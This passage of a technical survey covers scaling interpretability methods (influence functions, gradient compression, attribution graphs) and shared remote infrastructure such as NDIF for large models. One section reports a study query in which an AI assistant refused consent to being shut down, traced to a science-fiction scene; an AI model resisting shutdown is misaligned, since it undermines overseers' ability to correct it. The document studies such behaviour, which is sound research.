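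Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. They recommend that a transcoder have at least four times as many features as the model has neurons, which would make it impractically large for these models because they have so many neurons. They studied mainly dense models, so this advice rests on limited experiments. They used neurons to trace one dense model, Gemma 3 27B, and found neurons connected with apology and distress in its responses to repeated rejection.

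Faster tracing makes human labour a larger share of the work. A pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, and researchers usually sort them by hand into groups with similar meanings, called supernodes. *ADAG* automates this by grouping neurons that respond to the same input tokens and have similar effects on the output, then uses a language model to describe each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) instead gives a language model the feature descriptions and has it form the groups. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The paper also used it to annotate 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia, with a second prompt to pick out the ones worth examining by hand.

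## Influence functions: tracing behaviour to training data in models of 52 and 70 billion parameters

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had more or less weight in training. This helps identify the training data behind a behaviour, whereas an attribution graph can show how the model computes an answer. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. The technique relies on parameter gradients, so storage limits it more than it limits methods based on activation gradients.

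### The influence score

The researcher starts with a query, which is a prompt together with an answer whose origins they want to trace. Retraining the model without a training example would show directly how that example affected the answer, but this takes one training run per example. The influence score estimates the effect from the finished model:

influence = qᵀ H⁻¹ g.

- **g** is the parameter gradient of the loss on the training example. Training on the example pushes the weights in the direction −g.
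- **H** is the Hessian of the loss over the whole training set, here with one second derivative for every pair of weights. It measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in steep directions, where the rest of the training data would pull the weights back.
- **q** is the parameter gradient of the loss on the query. It converts the movement of the weights into a change in the query's loss.

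A positive score means giving the example more weight would make the answer more likely. With n training examples, adding a second copy of an example lowers the query's loss by roughly that example's score divided by n.

Suppose a model has only two weights and q = (1, 1). Training example A has the gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, A scores 2/4 = 0.5 and B scores 1/0.5 = 2. B is now more influential because the other training data barely constrain the second weight, which is the one B changes.

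The formula assumes that training ended at a unique minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case H has no inverse. Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small damping constant λ to its diagonal.

### Why the exact score is out of reach

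A model with N weights has a Hessian with N² entries. For 70 billion weights, that is 4.9 × 10²¹ entries, or about 10 billion terabytes at 16 bits each. Inverting the matrix by standard methods takes on the order of N³ operations, here 3.4 × 10³², which is over 500 million times the compute that trained Chinchilla. Older methods such as LiSSA avoid building the matrix and approximate the product H⁻¹q iteratively. Each query often needs thousands of iterations, and each iteration takes at least as much compute as a gradient.

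The other obstacle is the gradient g, because every training example has its own. One gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). For a 70-billion-parameter model it is 140 GB, so the gradients of 3.8 million examples would fill about 530 PB, nearly five times the data stored for Gemma Scope 2. A researcher who doesn't store the gradients has to recompute them for every new query. Over a whole pre-training corpus, that takes about as much compute as training the model.

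### EK-FAC on a single layer

Grosse, Bae and colleagues, a group mainly at Anthropic, were the first to apply influence functions to language models of this size. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) covers four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million.

They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It handles each weight matrix separately and ignores second derivatives between weights in different matrices. Take a layer y = Wx with M inputs and P outputs. For one token, its parameter gradient is W̄ = ȳxᵀ, so every entry is the product of an input and an output gradient. EK-FAC uses this structure as follows:

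1. Run text through the model, sample each next token from the model's own predictions, and backpropagate to obtain x and ȳ.
2. Average xxᵀ over many tokens to get an M × M matrix A, and average ȳȳᵀ to get a P × P matrix S.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S, and put them in matrices Q_A and Q_S. They give new axes along which the inputs, and likewise the output gradients, are uncorrelated.
4. Express the gradients in the new axes, as Q_Sᵀ W̄ Q_A, and average the square of each entry. The result is a P × M table Λ, with one curvature for each pair of axes.
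5. For a query, rotate its gradient into the new axes, divide each entry by its curvature plus λ, and rotate the result back.

An older version, K-FAC, skips step 4 and multiplies the eigenvalues of A and S to get the curvatures. This is accurate only if the inputs and output gradients are independent. EK-FAC measures the curvatures directly but keeps the same axes.

In a model with Chinchilla's dimensions, the first matrix of an MLP block has M = 8,192 inputs and P = 32,768 outputs, so it has 268 million weights. Its exact Hessian would have 7.2 × 10¹⁶ entries. EK-FAC stores 1.4 billion numbers, mostly the eigenvectors of S. This is feasible, but it is still over five times the number of weights. Grosse and colleagues split the matrices into smaller blocks for their largest models, and they left out the attention weights. Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute but is done only once per model.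 After that, each query needs only a few matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA needs thousands of steps.

### Sharing one pass over the training data

EK-FAC does not reduce the number of training gradients needed, so Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to compute fewer of them. One was to filter the training text with TF-IDF, which scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. They then computed gradients for only the 10,000 best matches. The filter takes little compute, but it misses training text that influenced the answer without sharing the query's vocabulary.

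The other was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries before discarding it. The query gradients then have to stay in memory, and at full size only a handful would fit. Grosse and colleagues therefore multiplied each query gradient by H⁻¹ and stored the result as a rank-32 approximation, a sum of 32 products of a column and a row. For the 8,192 × 32,768 matrix, this takes 1.3 million numbers instead of 268 million. The compression let hundreds of queries share one pass over the training data, and it barely changed the scores in tests on the 52-billion-parameter model.

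The researchers estimated that, for most queries, they would need to scan about 5 million random sequences to find as many highly influential ones as the text search had found. They scanned at least 10 million, which is 5.1 billion tokens at 512 tokens per sequence. Computing the gradients on that many tokens for the 52-billion-parameter model takes roughly 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or two months on one A100 at peak speed. The scanned sequences were only a fraction of the pre-training data, so the scan probably missed some that were more influential than those it found.

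### What the scores showed, and how the team checked them

In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, asks its crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues took such results as evidence that the model was imitating characters in its training data rather than planning for its own survival. However, the answer came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores came from smaller models that had only been pre-trained. The scores therefore suggest where a model could have learned such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it.

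Influence was spread over many training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. No single sequence came close to accounting for an answer, which is evidence against simple memorization in these cases. A training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

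Grosse and colleagues checked the scores against the proximal Bregman response function instead of retraining. To compute it, a researcher trains the finished model further on one example, with penalties for moving the weights and for changing the model's outputs on other data. This is closer to what the formula estimates than retraining from scratch is, but it doesn't show how well the formula describes the original training.

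The comparison covered the 810-million-parameter language model and small networks trained on standard datasets. EK-FAC matched the standard about as well as LiSSA did, in far less time, and both matched it better than the plain dot product of q and g did. The largest model in the study was 64 times the size of the largest one in this comparison.

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace a fine-tuned model's answer to its pre-training data. Their score uses the pre-training Hessian to estimate how an example moved the pre-trained weights, and the fine-tuning Hessian to estimate how much of that movement survived, so it needs an EK-FAC fit for each stage. They applied it to dolly-v2-3b, which has 3 billion parameters, and chose candidate examples by similarity of meaning. This depends less on exact wording than TF-IDF does,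 but still excludes text on unrelated subjects. The two-stage score did better than the ordinary one on a test of tracing facts to their sources.

### Compressing gradients as the program computes them

Grosse and colleagues rejected storing training gradients because reading them from disk would take longer than recomputing them. Later researchers compressed the gradients enough to make them worth storing. They compute each gradient once, save the compressed copy, and use it for every later query.

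The gradient of an M × P weight matrix is a sum of one product ȳxᵀ per token, so a program can save space without losing information by storing x and ȳ instead of the full gradient. For T tokens, this takes T(M + P) numbers rather than MP. The largest weight matrices in Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, are 8,192 × 43,008, so for an example of 512 tokens x and ȳ take about a thirteenth of the space. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that calculates which form needs fewer FLOPs for each layer and operation. The library ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 GPUs. The speed tests used only 512 training sequences, so they show that the calculation fits on the hardware but not that a large search would be practical.

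A thirteenfold saving would still leave tens of petabytes for 3.8 million examples, so most methods also discard information. One way is to multiply each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to r numbers. Dot products between these short vectors approximate those between the full gradients. But *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) points out that a dense random matrix has r × N entries, so the projection takes more compute than the gradient itself, and the matrix takes more memory than the model. The paper instead keeps a random subset of the gradient's entries. In small classification tasks, this method found mislabelled training examples about as well as a dense projection.

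LoGRA, which Sang Keun Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two small random matrices for each layer. One shortens x to d₁ numbers and the other shortens ȳ to d₂ numbers. The program multiplies the two shortened vectors for each token and adds up the products, which gives a d₂ × d₁ matrix. Projecting the full gradient from both sides would give the same matrix, but LoGRA never has to build that gradient. It also avoids most of the multiplications that make parameter gradients take more compute than activation gradients.

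### LoRIF: a column and a row for each matrix

Increasing d₁ and d₂ improves LoGRA's scores but takes more space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the projected matrix further by replacing it with a rank-1 approximation, the product of one column and one row, which takes d₁ + d₂ numbers instead of d₁ × d₂.

For the 8,192 × 43,008 matrices in Apertus-70B, the largest projection tested has d₁ = 128 and d₂ = 672. At that size, LoGRA would store 86,016 numbers per example for each matrix, while LoRIF stores 800. LoGRA's setting for this model is d₁ = 16 and d₂ = 84, so it stores 1,344 numbers. LoRIF therefore uses less storage while working in a space with 64 times as many dimensions.

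The approximation is rough. In Apertus-70B, the column and row capture 55 per cent of the squared size of the projected gradients in the MLP layers and 74 per cent in the attention layers. In GPT-2 small, they capture only 30 and 38 per cent. But Li and colleagues found that a rough copy of a large projection gave better scores than an accurate copy of a small one using the same storage.

A larger projection makes the Hessian a problem again. With D = d₁ × d₂ dimensions per layer, LoGRA needs a D × D matrix. At D = 86,016, this takes 30 GB at 32 bits, for one weight matrix out of hundreds. LoRIF keeps only the r directions v₁, …, v_r in which the training gradients vary most, which it finds with a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). If σᵢ² measures the total squared size of the training gradients along vᵢ, a formula called the Woodbury identity gives

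influence ≈ (1/λ) [q·g − Σ σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) · (q·vᵢ)(g·vᵢ)],

where q and g are now the projected gradients and the sum runs over the r directions. The program starts with the plain dot product and subtracts most of the contribution from directions that many training examples share. If σᵢ² is nine times λ, it removes 90 per cent. With r = 512, the directions take up 0.18 GB instead of 30.

### The saving on GPT-2 and its price

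Li and colleagues timed 1,000 queries against about 233,000 training examples on GPT-2 small. LoGRA took 211 seconds and spent 96 per cent of that time loading gradients. Rank-1 storage reduced the total to 11 seconds, and the truncated SVD reduced it to 7.

This thirtyfold gain is for projections of equal size, and the compressed scores are less accurate. Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the linear datamodelling score. They trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training data and averaged the five models' losses on each query. They then predicted each average by adding up the influence scores of the examples in that half. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the averages, so 1 is perfect. At the projection size used in the timing test, LoGRA scored 0.31, and rank-1 storage without the truncated SVD scored 0.19.

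LoRIF uses larger projections to recover the lost accuracy, but this reduces the time saved. The table compares settings with similar accuracy and gives times for 487 queries.

| Method | Agreement with retraining | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing all gradients | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGRA, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, large (rank 32) | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
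| LoGRA, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGRA, small | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |

LoRIF saves the most when a researcher can accept low accuracy. At the highest accuracy, it needs rank 32, saves little space and takes longer than LoGRA. EK-FAC is the most accurate but would need 20 hours of recomputation for every new batch of queries.

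### 3.8 million examples on a 70-billion-parameter model

For Apertus-70B, the team indexed the 3.8 million examples that its developers had used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions from sample answers. They cut each example to 512 tokens and ran 1,000 queries.

Retraining a model of this size hundreds of times was impossible, so the evaluation used a tail-patch test. The test trains the finished model for one step on the 48 examples with the highest scores for a query, then measures how much the probability of the query's answer rises.

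| Method | Tail-patch score | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| LoRIF, smaller projection | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| LoRIF, larger projection | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

The larger LoRIF index takes up about 1.4 TB, roughly 370,000 times less than the raw gradients would. One server can easily hold it, and a query takes less than a second.

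Building the index takes far longer than using it. Computing and compressing the gradients took between 180 and 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, whichever method was used. The larger LoRIF index took 20 hours longer to build than LoGRA's, and its faster searches would make up for this only after 295 batches of 1,000 queries. Its higher tail-patch score is a better reason to choose it.

Li and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how relevant the top-ranked example was to each query. It rated 16 per cent of LoRIF's examples completely irrelevant, compared with 41 per cent of LoGRA's. A low-rated example may still be scored correctly, since a model might learn from text on another subject, but it would be hard for an auditor to use.

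### EOGP: one bit per number

Heo and colleagues choose the directions to keep more carefully and store each coordinate less precisely. Their method, EOGP (eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection), has three steps for each weight matrix:

1. Express the gradient in EK-FAC's axes, rescale it by the square root of the damped curvature, and keep the axes with the largest curvatures, about 262,000 of them.
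2. Use principal component analysis on 10,000 training gradients to find the directions within this space that capture the most variation, and keep between 256 and 8,192 of these.
3. Store only the sign of each coordinate, along with the average absolute size of all the coordinates.

For example, the program stores the coordinates (0.9, −0.3, 0.6) as the signs (+, −, +) and a size of 0.6, and later reads them as (0.6, −0.6, 0.6). It keeps the query's coordinates at full precision.

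EOGP covers 448 weight matrices in OLMo 2 32B, the largest model tested. With 256 coordinates per matrix, it uses 32 bytes per matrix for the signs and 2 for the size, so a training example takes 448 × 34 = 15,232 bytes. The full gradient takes 62.4 GB, about four million times as much. At less than 16 KB per example, EOGP remained competitive with other compression methods that used over 100 times the space.

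These figures leave out the matrices for step 2, which all examples share. The matrices take up about 60 GB at 256 coordinates and 481 GB at 2,048. At 256 coordinates, 3.8 million examples would take up 58 GB, about as much as the matrices, but the matrices' share of the storage shrinks as the dataset grows. Compression also doesn't remove the need for backward passes. With 2,048 coordinates, processing one example on the 32-billion-parameter model took about a quarter of a second on one B200 GPU, so 3.8 million would take about 11 days.

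### Shortening or replacing the backward pass

Computing gradients now takes the most time, so some researchers compute only part of each gradient. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) simplified LoRIF to find fine-tuning examples that make a model less safe. They dropped the Hessian and ran the backward pass through only the last four transformer layers. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

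In tests on mathematics questions, using four layers worked almost as well as using six or eight, while using two was noticeably worse. Using so few layers may miss some kinds of influence, because Grosse and colleagues had found that influence was spread about evenly over the layers, with the most abstract patterns in the middle ones. The method was still good enough for Reddy and colleagues to filter training data. They removed the fifth of the dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then fine-tuned models from three families on the rest. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded up to 22 per cent less often against these models than against models trained on the full dataset, and the filter did better than one that used a language model to judge the text.

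*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids the backward pass for most examples. It computes gradients for a small sample of training examples and queries, then trains an encoder, a small network that turns text into a vector, to reproduce the similarities between those gradients. The encoder processes the remaining examples in a forward pass, without running the large model.

With Qwen3-4B as the model to explain, an encoder of 68 million parameters ran 35 times faster than LoGRA, and 18 times faster than LoGRA on a smaller Qwen3 model used as a stand-in. Counting set-up, it took less total time than the stand-in after about 25,000 examples. In another test, with Pythia-1B as the model, Kachler and colleagues searched 10,000 conversations for 66 toxic ones. Influcoder took 126 seconds plus 247 for set-up, and scored 0.646 on a measure where 1 is perfect. LESS, which compares the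 gradients directly, took 4,801 seconds and scored 0.659. Without the gradient-based training, the same encoder scored 0.544, so it had learned something from the gradients beyond similarity of meaning.

The encoder does much worse on kinds of text missing from its sample, which is a serious weakness for finding unexpected sources of a behaviour. It also approximates a simplified score that uses only the gradients of small LoRA matrices and leaves out the Hessian.

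### How much the tests establish

Direct retraining tests of individual scores have been done only on small models. In the strictest one, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 1,024 sequences, then repeated the fine-tuning 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. The effect of one sequence is small compared with the random variation between training runs, so they repeated the whole procedure with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in total. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, so the scores were informative, but their exact ranking of the examples was unreliable.

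Another retraining study tests whether influential examples contain what the model learned from them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one GPT-2-type model on the full data and another on the same data without any sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have been responsible, and a good method should rank them highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but many didn't contain the pattern or fact, and the proportion varied with the task, the model's size and the method.

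The evidence for large models is less direct. Heo and colleagues measured how closely EOGP's rankings on OLMo 2 agreed with those of EK-FAC, which is itself an approximation. They justified this comparison with results from GPT-2, where the methods that agreed best with EK-FAC also tended to predict retraining best. The rank correlation was 0.95 when they compared the top 20 examples and 0.84 when they compared whole rankings. It is unknown whether this holds at 32 billion parameters. EOGP also builds on EK-FAC's axes, which could give it an advantage in this test. EOGP still agreed better with EK-FAC when Heo and colleagues gave two competing methods the same EK-FAC rescaling, so the shared approximation can't be the only reason for its lead.

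The tail-patch test does use the large model, but it measures the effect of training the finished model further on the examples, rather than their effect during the original training. It also favours gradient methods, because a training step on examples whose gradients resemble the query's will usually make the answer more likely. On GPT-2, the plain dot product of projected gradients scored 0.06 for agreement with retraining, less than a fifth of LoGRA's 0.31. On OLMo-3-7B, its tail-patch score was three quarters of LoGRA's. The models and data differ, but the contrast suggests that the tail-patch test is much less sensitive to errors in the Hessian than the retraining test is.

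A surprising result can be hard to interpret without retraining the model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Laura Ruis and colleagues that applied EK-FAC to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a factual answer appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Either the scores missed the real sources, or the models had learned many of these facts from other text.

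### The training data as well as the weights

A researcher who has only a model's weights can compute q, but g requires the text of the training example, and the Hessian is an average over the training set. Grosse and colleagues had access to Anthropic's pre-training data. The large-scale tests by Li and colleagues and by Heo and colleagues used OLMo and Apertus models, whose developers had published the fine-tuning data. The results of these tests cover only that data.

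Pre-training corpora are far larger. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would make 2.7 billion examples of 512 tokens. With EOGP's smallest setting, the gradients for these examples would fit in about 45 TB, which a research group could afford to store. Computing the gradients would take about as much compute as training the model, or 60 years on one A100 at peak speed.

If the training data are secret, a researcher can still compute influence scores for similar public text, because the formula estimates the effect of adding an example whether or not the model has seen it. These scores indicate what kind of text would strengthen a behaviour, but they can't identify the text that produced it.

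## The National Deep Inference Fabric: many researchers sharing one copy of a large model

Every method described so far requires a copy of the model in GPU memory, and influence functions also require its training data. Above about 70 billion parameters, the model usually spans several machines, which complicates even simple experiments. Changing three neurons takes a few lines of code in a model that fits on one GPU. In a sharded model such as Llama 3.1 405B, the program must first load 810 GB of weights, then find which processors hold those neurons, gather their values and put the changed ones back in the right places.

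The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that runs researchers' experiments on large open-weight models it has already loaded. A team at Northeastern University developed it along with NNsight, a Python library for writing the experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who ran the survey of 184 interpretability papers, presented both in 2024.

### How an experiment runs on a remote model

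A neural network's computation is a graph of values connected by operations such as matrix multiplications. NNsight represents an experiment as a second graph, the intervention graph, which attaches to the first. A getter edge copies a value out of the model for the experiment to use, and a setter edge puts a value back. In one example, a setter sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which makes the model give an answer such as "lie" instead of "truth". The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass.

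A remote experiment has six steps:

1. The researcher's computer loads an empty version of the model, which records the shape of every weight matrix but contains no weights. NNsight uses it to build the intervention graph.
2. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which places it in a queue for the chosen model.
3. When the request reaches the front, the processor in charge passes the whole graph to all the others that hold part of the model.
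4. The model runs forward. When the experiment needs a value that is split across processors, NDIF gathers the pieces, applies the experiment's operations to the complete value and splits it again.
5. If the experiment asks for gradients, the model runs backward, and NNsight reads or changes each gradient as backpropagation reaches it.
6. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

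Researchers don't have to write sharding code. Switching from a local model to NDIF takes one extra setting, so researchers can test an experiment on a small model before sending it to a large one.

According to the *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, recent versions of NNsight run the researcher's code in a separate thread, which pauses at each requested value until the model has computed it. Researchers can therefore use ordinary Python conditions and loops, but they have to request activations in the order the model computes them, and gradients in reverse order. Requesting activations from layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because layer 2 has already run.

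### An example: attribution patching on Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a residual stream 16,384 numbers wide. Suppose a researcher wants to score the output of every MLP block at every token, using two prompts of 1,024 tokens. NNsight can bundle several passes into one request, called a session, so the researcher waits in the queue only once. The session would run two forward passes and one backward pass on the server and save only the score for each block and token.

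The two sets of activations and the gradients take up 12.7 GB at 16 bits, while the 129,024 scores take up about a quarter of a megabyte. Downloading the activations and gradients would take three and a half minutes at 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests. The arithmetic would take about a third of a second on eight NVIDIA H200 processors at peak speed, so a researcher who downloaded everything would spend nearly all the time waiting for the download.

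In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested a European copy of NDIF with 16 researchers and listed long activation downloads among its main limitations.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published code for remote attribution patching, and for training a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B. The probe code is only an illustration and would fail as printed, because it is written for activations 4,096 numbers wide, a quarter of the model's actual width.

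### Loading time and running time

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with the usual way of working on a computing cluster, where each researcher reserves a machine and loads the model. Their machine had four H100 GPUs. They timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples like the sentence about Mary and John.

| Model | Loading, cluster | Loading, NDIF | Patching one batch, cluster | Patching one batch, NDIF |
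|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47 s | 0.32 s | 0.26 s | 0.55 s |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 s | 0.42 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 s | 0.52 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 s | 0.70 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

Loading time on the cluster grew almost in proportion to model size, but on NDIF it stayed below one second because the weights were already in memory. Patching was slower on NDIF at every model size, mainly because of the time spent communicating with the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote execution improves running time for models of 3 billion parameters or more, but their figures support this only if running time includes loading.

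For Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF saves about 43 seconds of loading and adds 0.38 seconds to each batch. A researcher with a reserved machine would catch up after about 114 batches, so a longer analysis would finish sooner there. NDIF is more useful to someone who runs a few passes, studies the results and comes back an hour later. On a cluster, that person would have to pay for idle GPUs or reload the model.

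The benchmarks cover models only up to 70 billion parameters and include no backward passes, so they give no direct evidence of how fast gradient methods run on a model like Llama 3.1 405B.

Petals, a system from 2023, lets people share a model without a central cluster. Each volunteer's computer holds some of the layers, and activations pass between the computers over the internet. To patch an activation, researchers receive the residual stream at a chosen layer, change it on their own computer and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of Petals and NDIF on a server with one GPU. The two took about the same time to run a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it made the change on the server and returned only the final measurement. With a 1,024-token prompt on Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream at one layer is 34 MB. Sending it out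 and back at 60 MB per second would add more than a second to every patch.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also simulated between 1 and 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B on NDIF at the same time. Each simulated user requested one layer's output on a prompt of up to 24 words. With more users, response times varied more, and the median grew roughly in proportion to the number of users because NDIF ran a separate forward pass for each request. These requests were very small, whereas a full attribution graph can take thousands of backward passes. A job of that size on a shared model would delay everyone behind it in the queue.

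### Memory for backward passes

A shared model can serve fewer gradient requests at once than requests that only read activations, because gradient requests need far more memory. By the earlier formula for frozen weights and fused attention, a 1,024-token prompt on Llama 3.1 405B requires about 42 GB of saved activations. A server with eight H200 processors has about 1,130 GB of memory, which leaves roughly 320 GB after loading the weights. Eight such requests at once would need about 340 GB, which is more than the server has left.

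Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a design in which users take turns on each model, so only one request's activations occupy memory at a time. A backward pass can use all the spare memory and releases it before the next request starts. This makes other users wait but doesn't reduce the memory available to their requests. NNsight also deletes each of the experiment's intermediate values after the last step that uses it, unless the researcher has saved it. A single request could still be too large for the available memory, for example if its prompt is very long.

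Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues plan to combine several users' prompts in one forward pass, which would shorten the queue. This should work well for reading activations. But if even one user wanted gradients, the server might have to save activations for every prompt in the batch for the backward pass. The operator would probably need to run gradient requests separately or limit their size.

Methods that read attention weights need still more memory. *nnterp* (2025) presents a library that gives matching parts of different models the same names, so one experiment can run on many of them. It notes that NNsight can't read attention weights from FlashAttention. These methods therefore need standard attention, which would increase the saved activations in the example from 42 to 72 GB.

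Heithoff and colleagues found that their server also wasted memory because two models couldn't share a GPU. The server had eight GPUs with 48 GB each. GPT-2 small, whose weights take up about a quarter of a gigabyte at 16 bits, occupied a whole GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model took five, and an 8-billion-parameter model took the remaining two. Models spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed, but the server still handled most requests successfully, including more than 700 on its busiest day.

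### What NDIF offers in 2026

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older language model GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF's *Get Started* adds other sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and refers users to a status page for the full list.

NDIF does not always keep every available model in memory, but it can load models on request, including training checkpoints. In the November 2026 version of its server software, the first request for a model loads it, and the person who sent the request has to wait, as on an ordinary cluster. At the loading speed of the 70-billion-parameter test, Llama 3.1 405B would take about four minutes to load.

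The service is free, but users need an account and an access key. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computers are open only to research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can still use NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF also offers Workbench, a website for running experiments without writing code.

Researchers can compute gradients locally or remotely. The November 2026 version of *nnsight* takes gradients with respect to any internal value, and NDIF's technical guide has a section on doing this remotely. Remote users can also train small additions to a model, such as LoRA matrices, without downloading the model. *NDIF* (2026) lists studies that used the service to examine how models represent concepts across languages, process sentences and reason about what other people believe. These topics suggest that researchers use the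 service for more than demonstrations, but they don't show how often researchers need gradients. In the European trial, activation patching, which needs only forward passes, was one of the two most popular methods.

### Interpretability inside inference engines

NNsight normally runs language models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is flexible but slow at generating text. Companies that serve many users run their models on inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang. These engines combine tokens from many requests in each forward pass and store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. They also turn off gradient tracking, which rules out an ordinary backward pass.

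Several recent tools read or change activations while such an engine runs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) does this on sharded models of up to 70 billion parameters without extra forward passes and reports no loss of speed. The Deep Model Inspector (DMI) copies activations out of the engine in the background. It is still a research preview that supports only a few model families.

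*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK government's public code repository, works on much larger models. Its developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B on a single GPU and saved the residual stream at one layer. The plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library. It was about 20 per cent slower than vLLM without extraction. The developers also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations, which took just under two minutes with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two GPUs, and about four and a half minutes with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on sixteen H100s. Those sixteen GPUs have 1,280 GB of memory in total, too little for a trillion parameters at 16 bits, so the Kimi test must have used quantized weights.

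The developers tuned the plug-in on the same cluster they used for the speed tests, which may have favoured it. The plug-in was 10.6 times as fast as one release of the NNsight version that runs on vLLM. In a provisional test, a newer release matched the plug-in's speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

Neuronpedia, the website that hosts attribution graphs, now runs on its own engine, interp-engine, which uses vLLM by default. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that the engine processes more than 40 times as much text per second as Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It can read and change activations at 34 kinds of location, whereas vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream. Interp-engine also ran the Jacobian lens about seven times faster than Transformers.

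All these speeds are for forward passes. Researchers need backward passes to compute the Jacobian lens's matrix, but not to apply it. The inference engine only applies the finished matrix, so the sevenfold gain doesn't reduce the compute needed to make the lens. NNsight's version for vLLM lets researchers intervene in the forward pass, the token scores and the choice of the next token, but its design has no backward phase.

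Inference engines therefore work well for probing, steering and collecting activations for sparse autoencoders, as Goodfire did with Kimi K2 Thinking. Attribution patching, attribution graphs and influence functions still need software that can run a backward pass. A researcher could combine the two by using gradients in NNsight to choose promising components, then measuring their exact effects in a faster engine. The gain might be smaller than in the benchmarks, which measured text generation, because patching a fixed prompt takes a single forward pass and benefits less from stored keys and values.

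### The operator's choice of models, and who pays

Sharing a model makes it much cheaper for each researcher to use. Researchers can request a model, but the operator decides which ones to load on the available hardware. The largest model featured on NDIF's website dates from July 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model in December 2026, and its weights alone would fill 40 H200 processors at 16-bit precision. Loading it would probably mean removing several smaller models that more people use.

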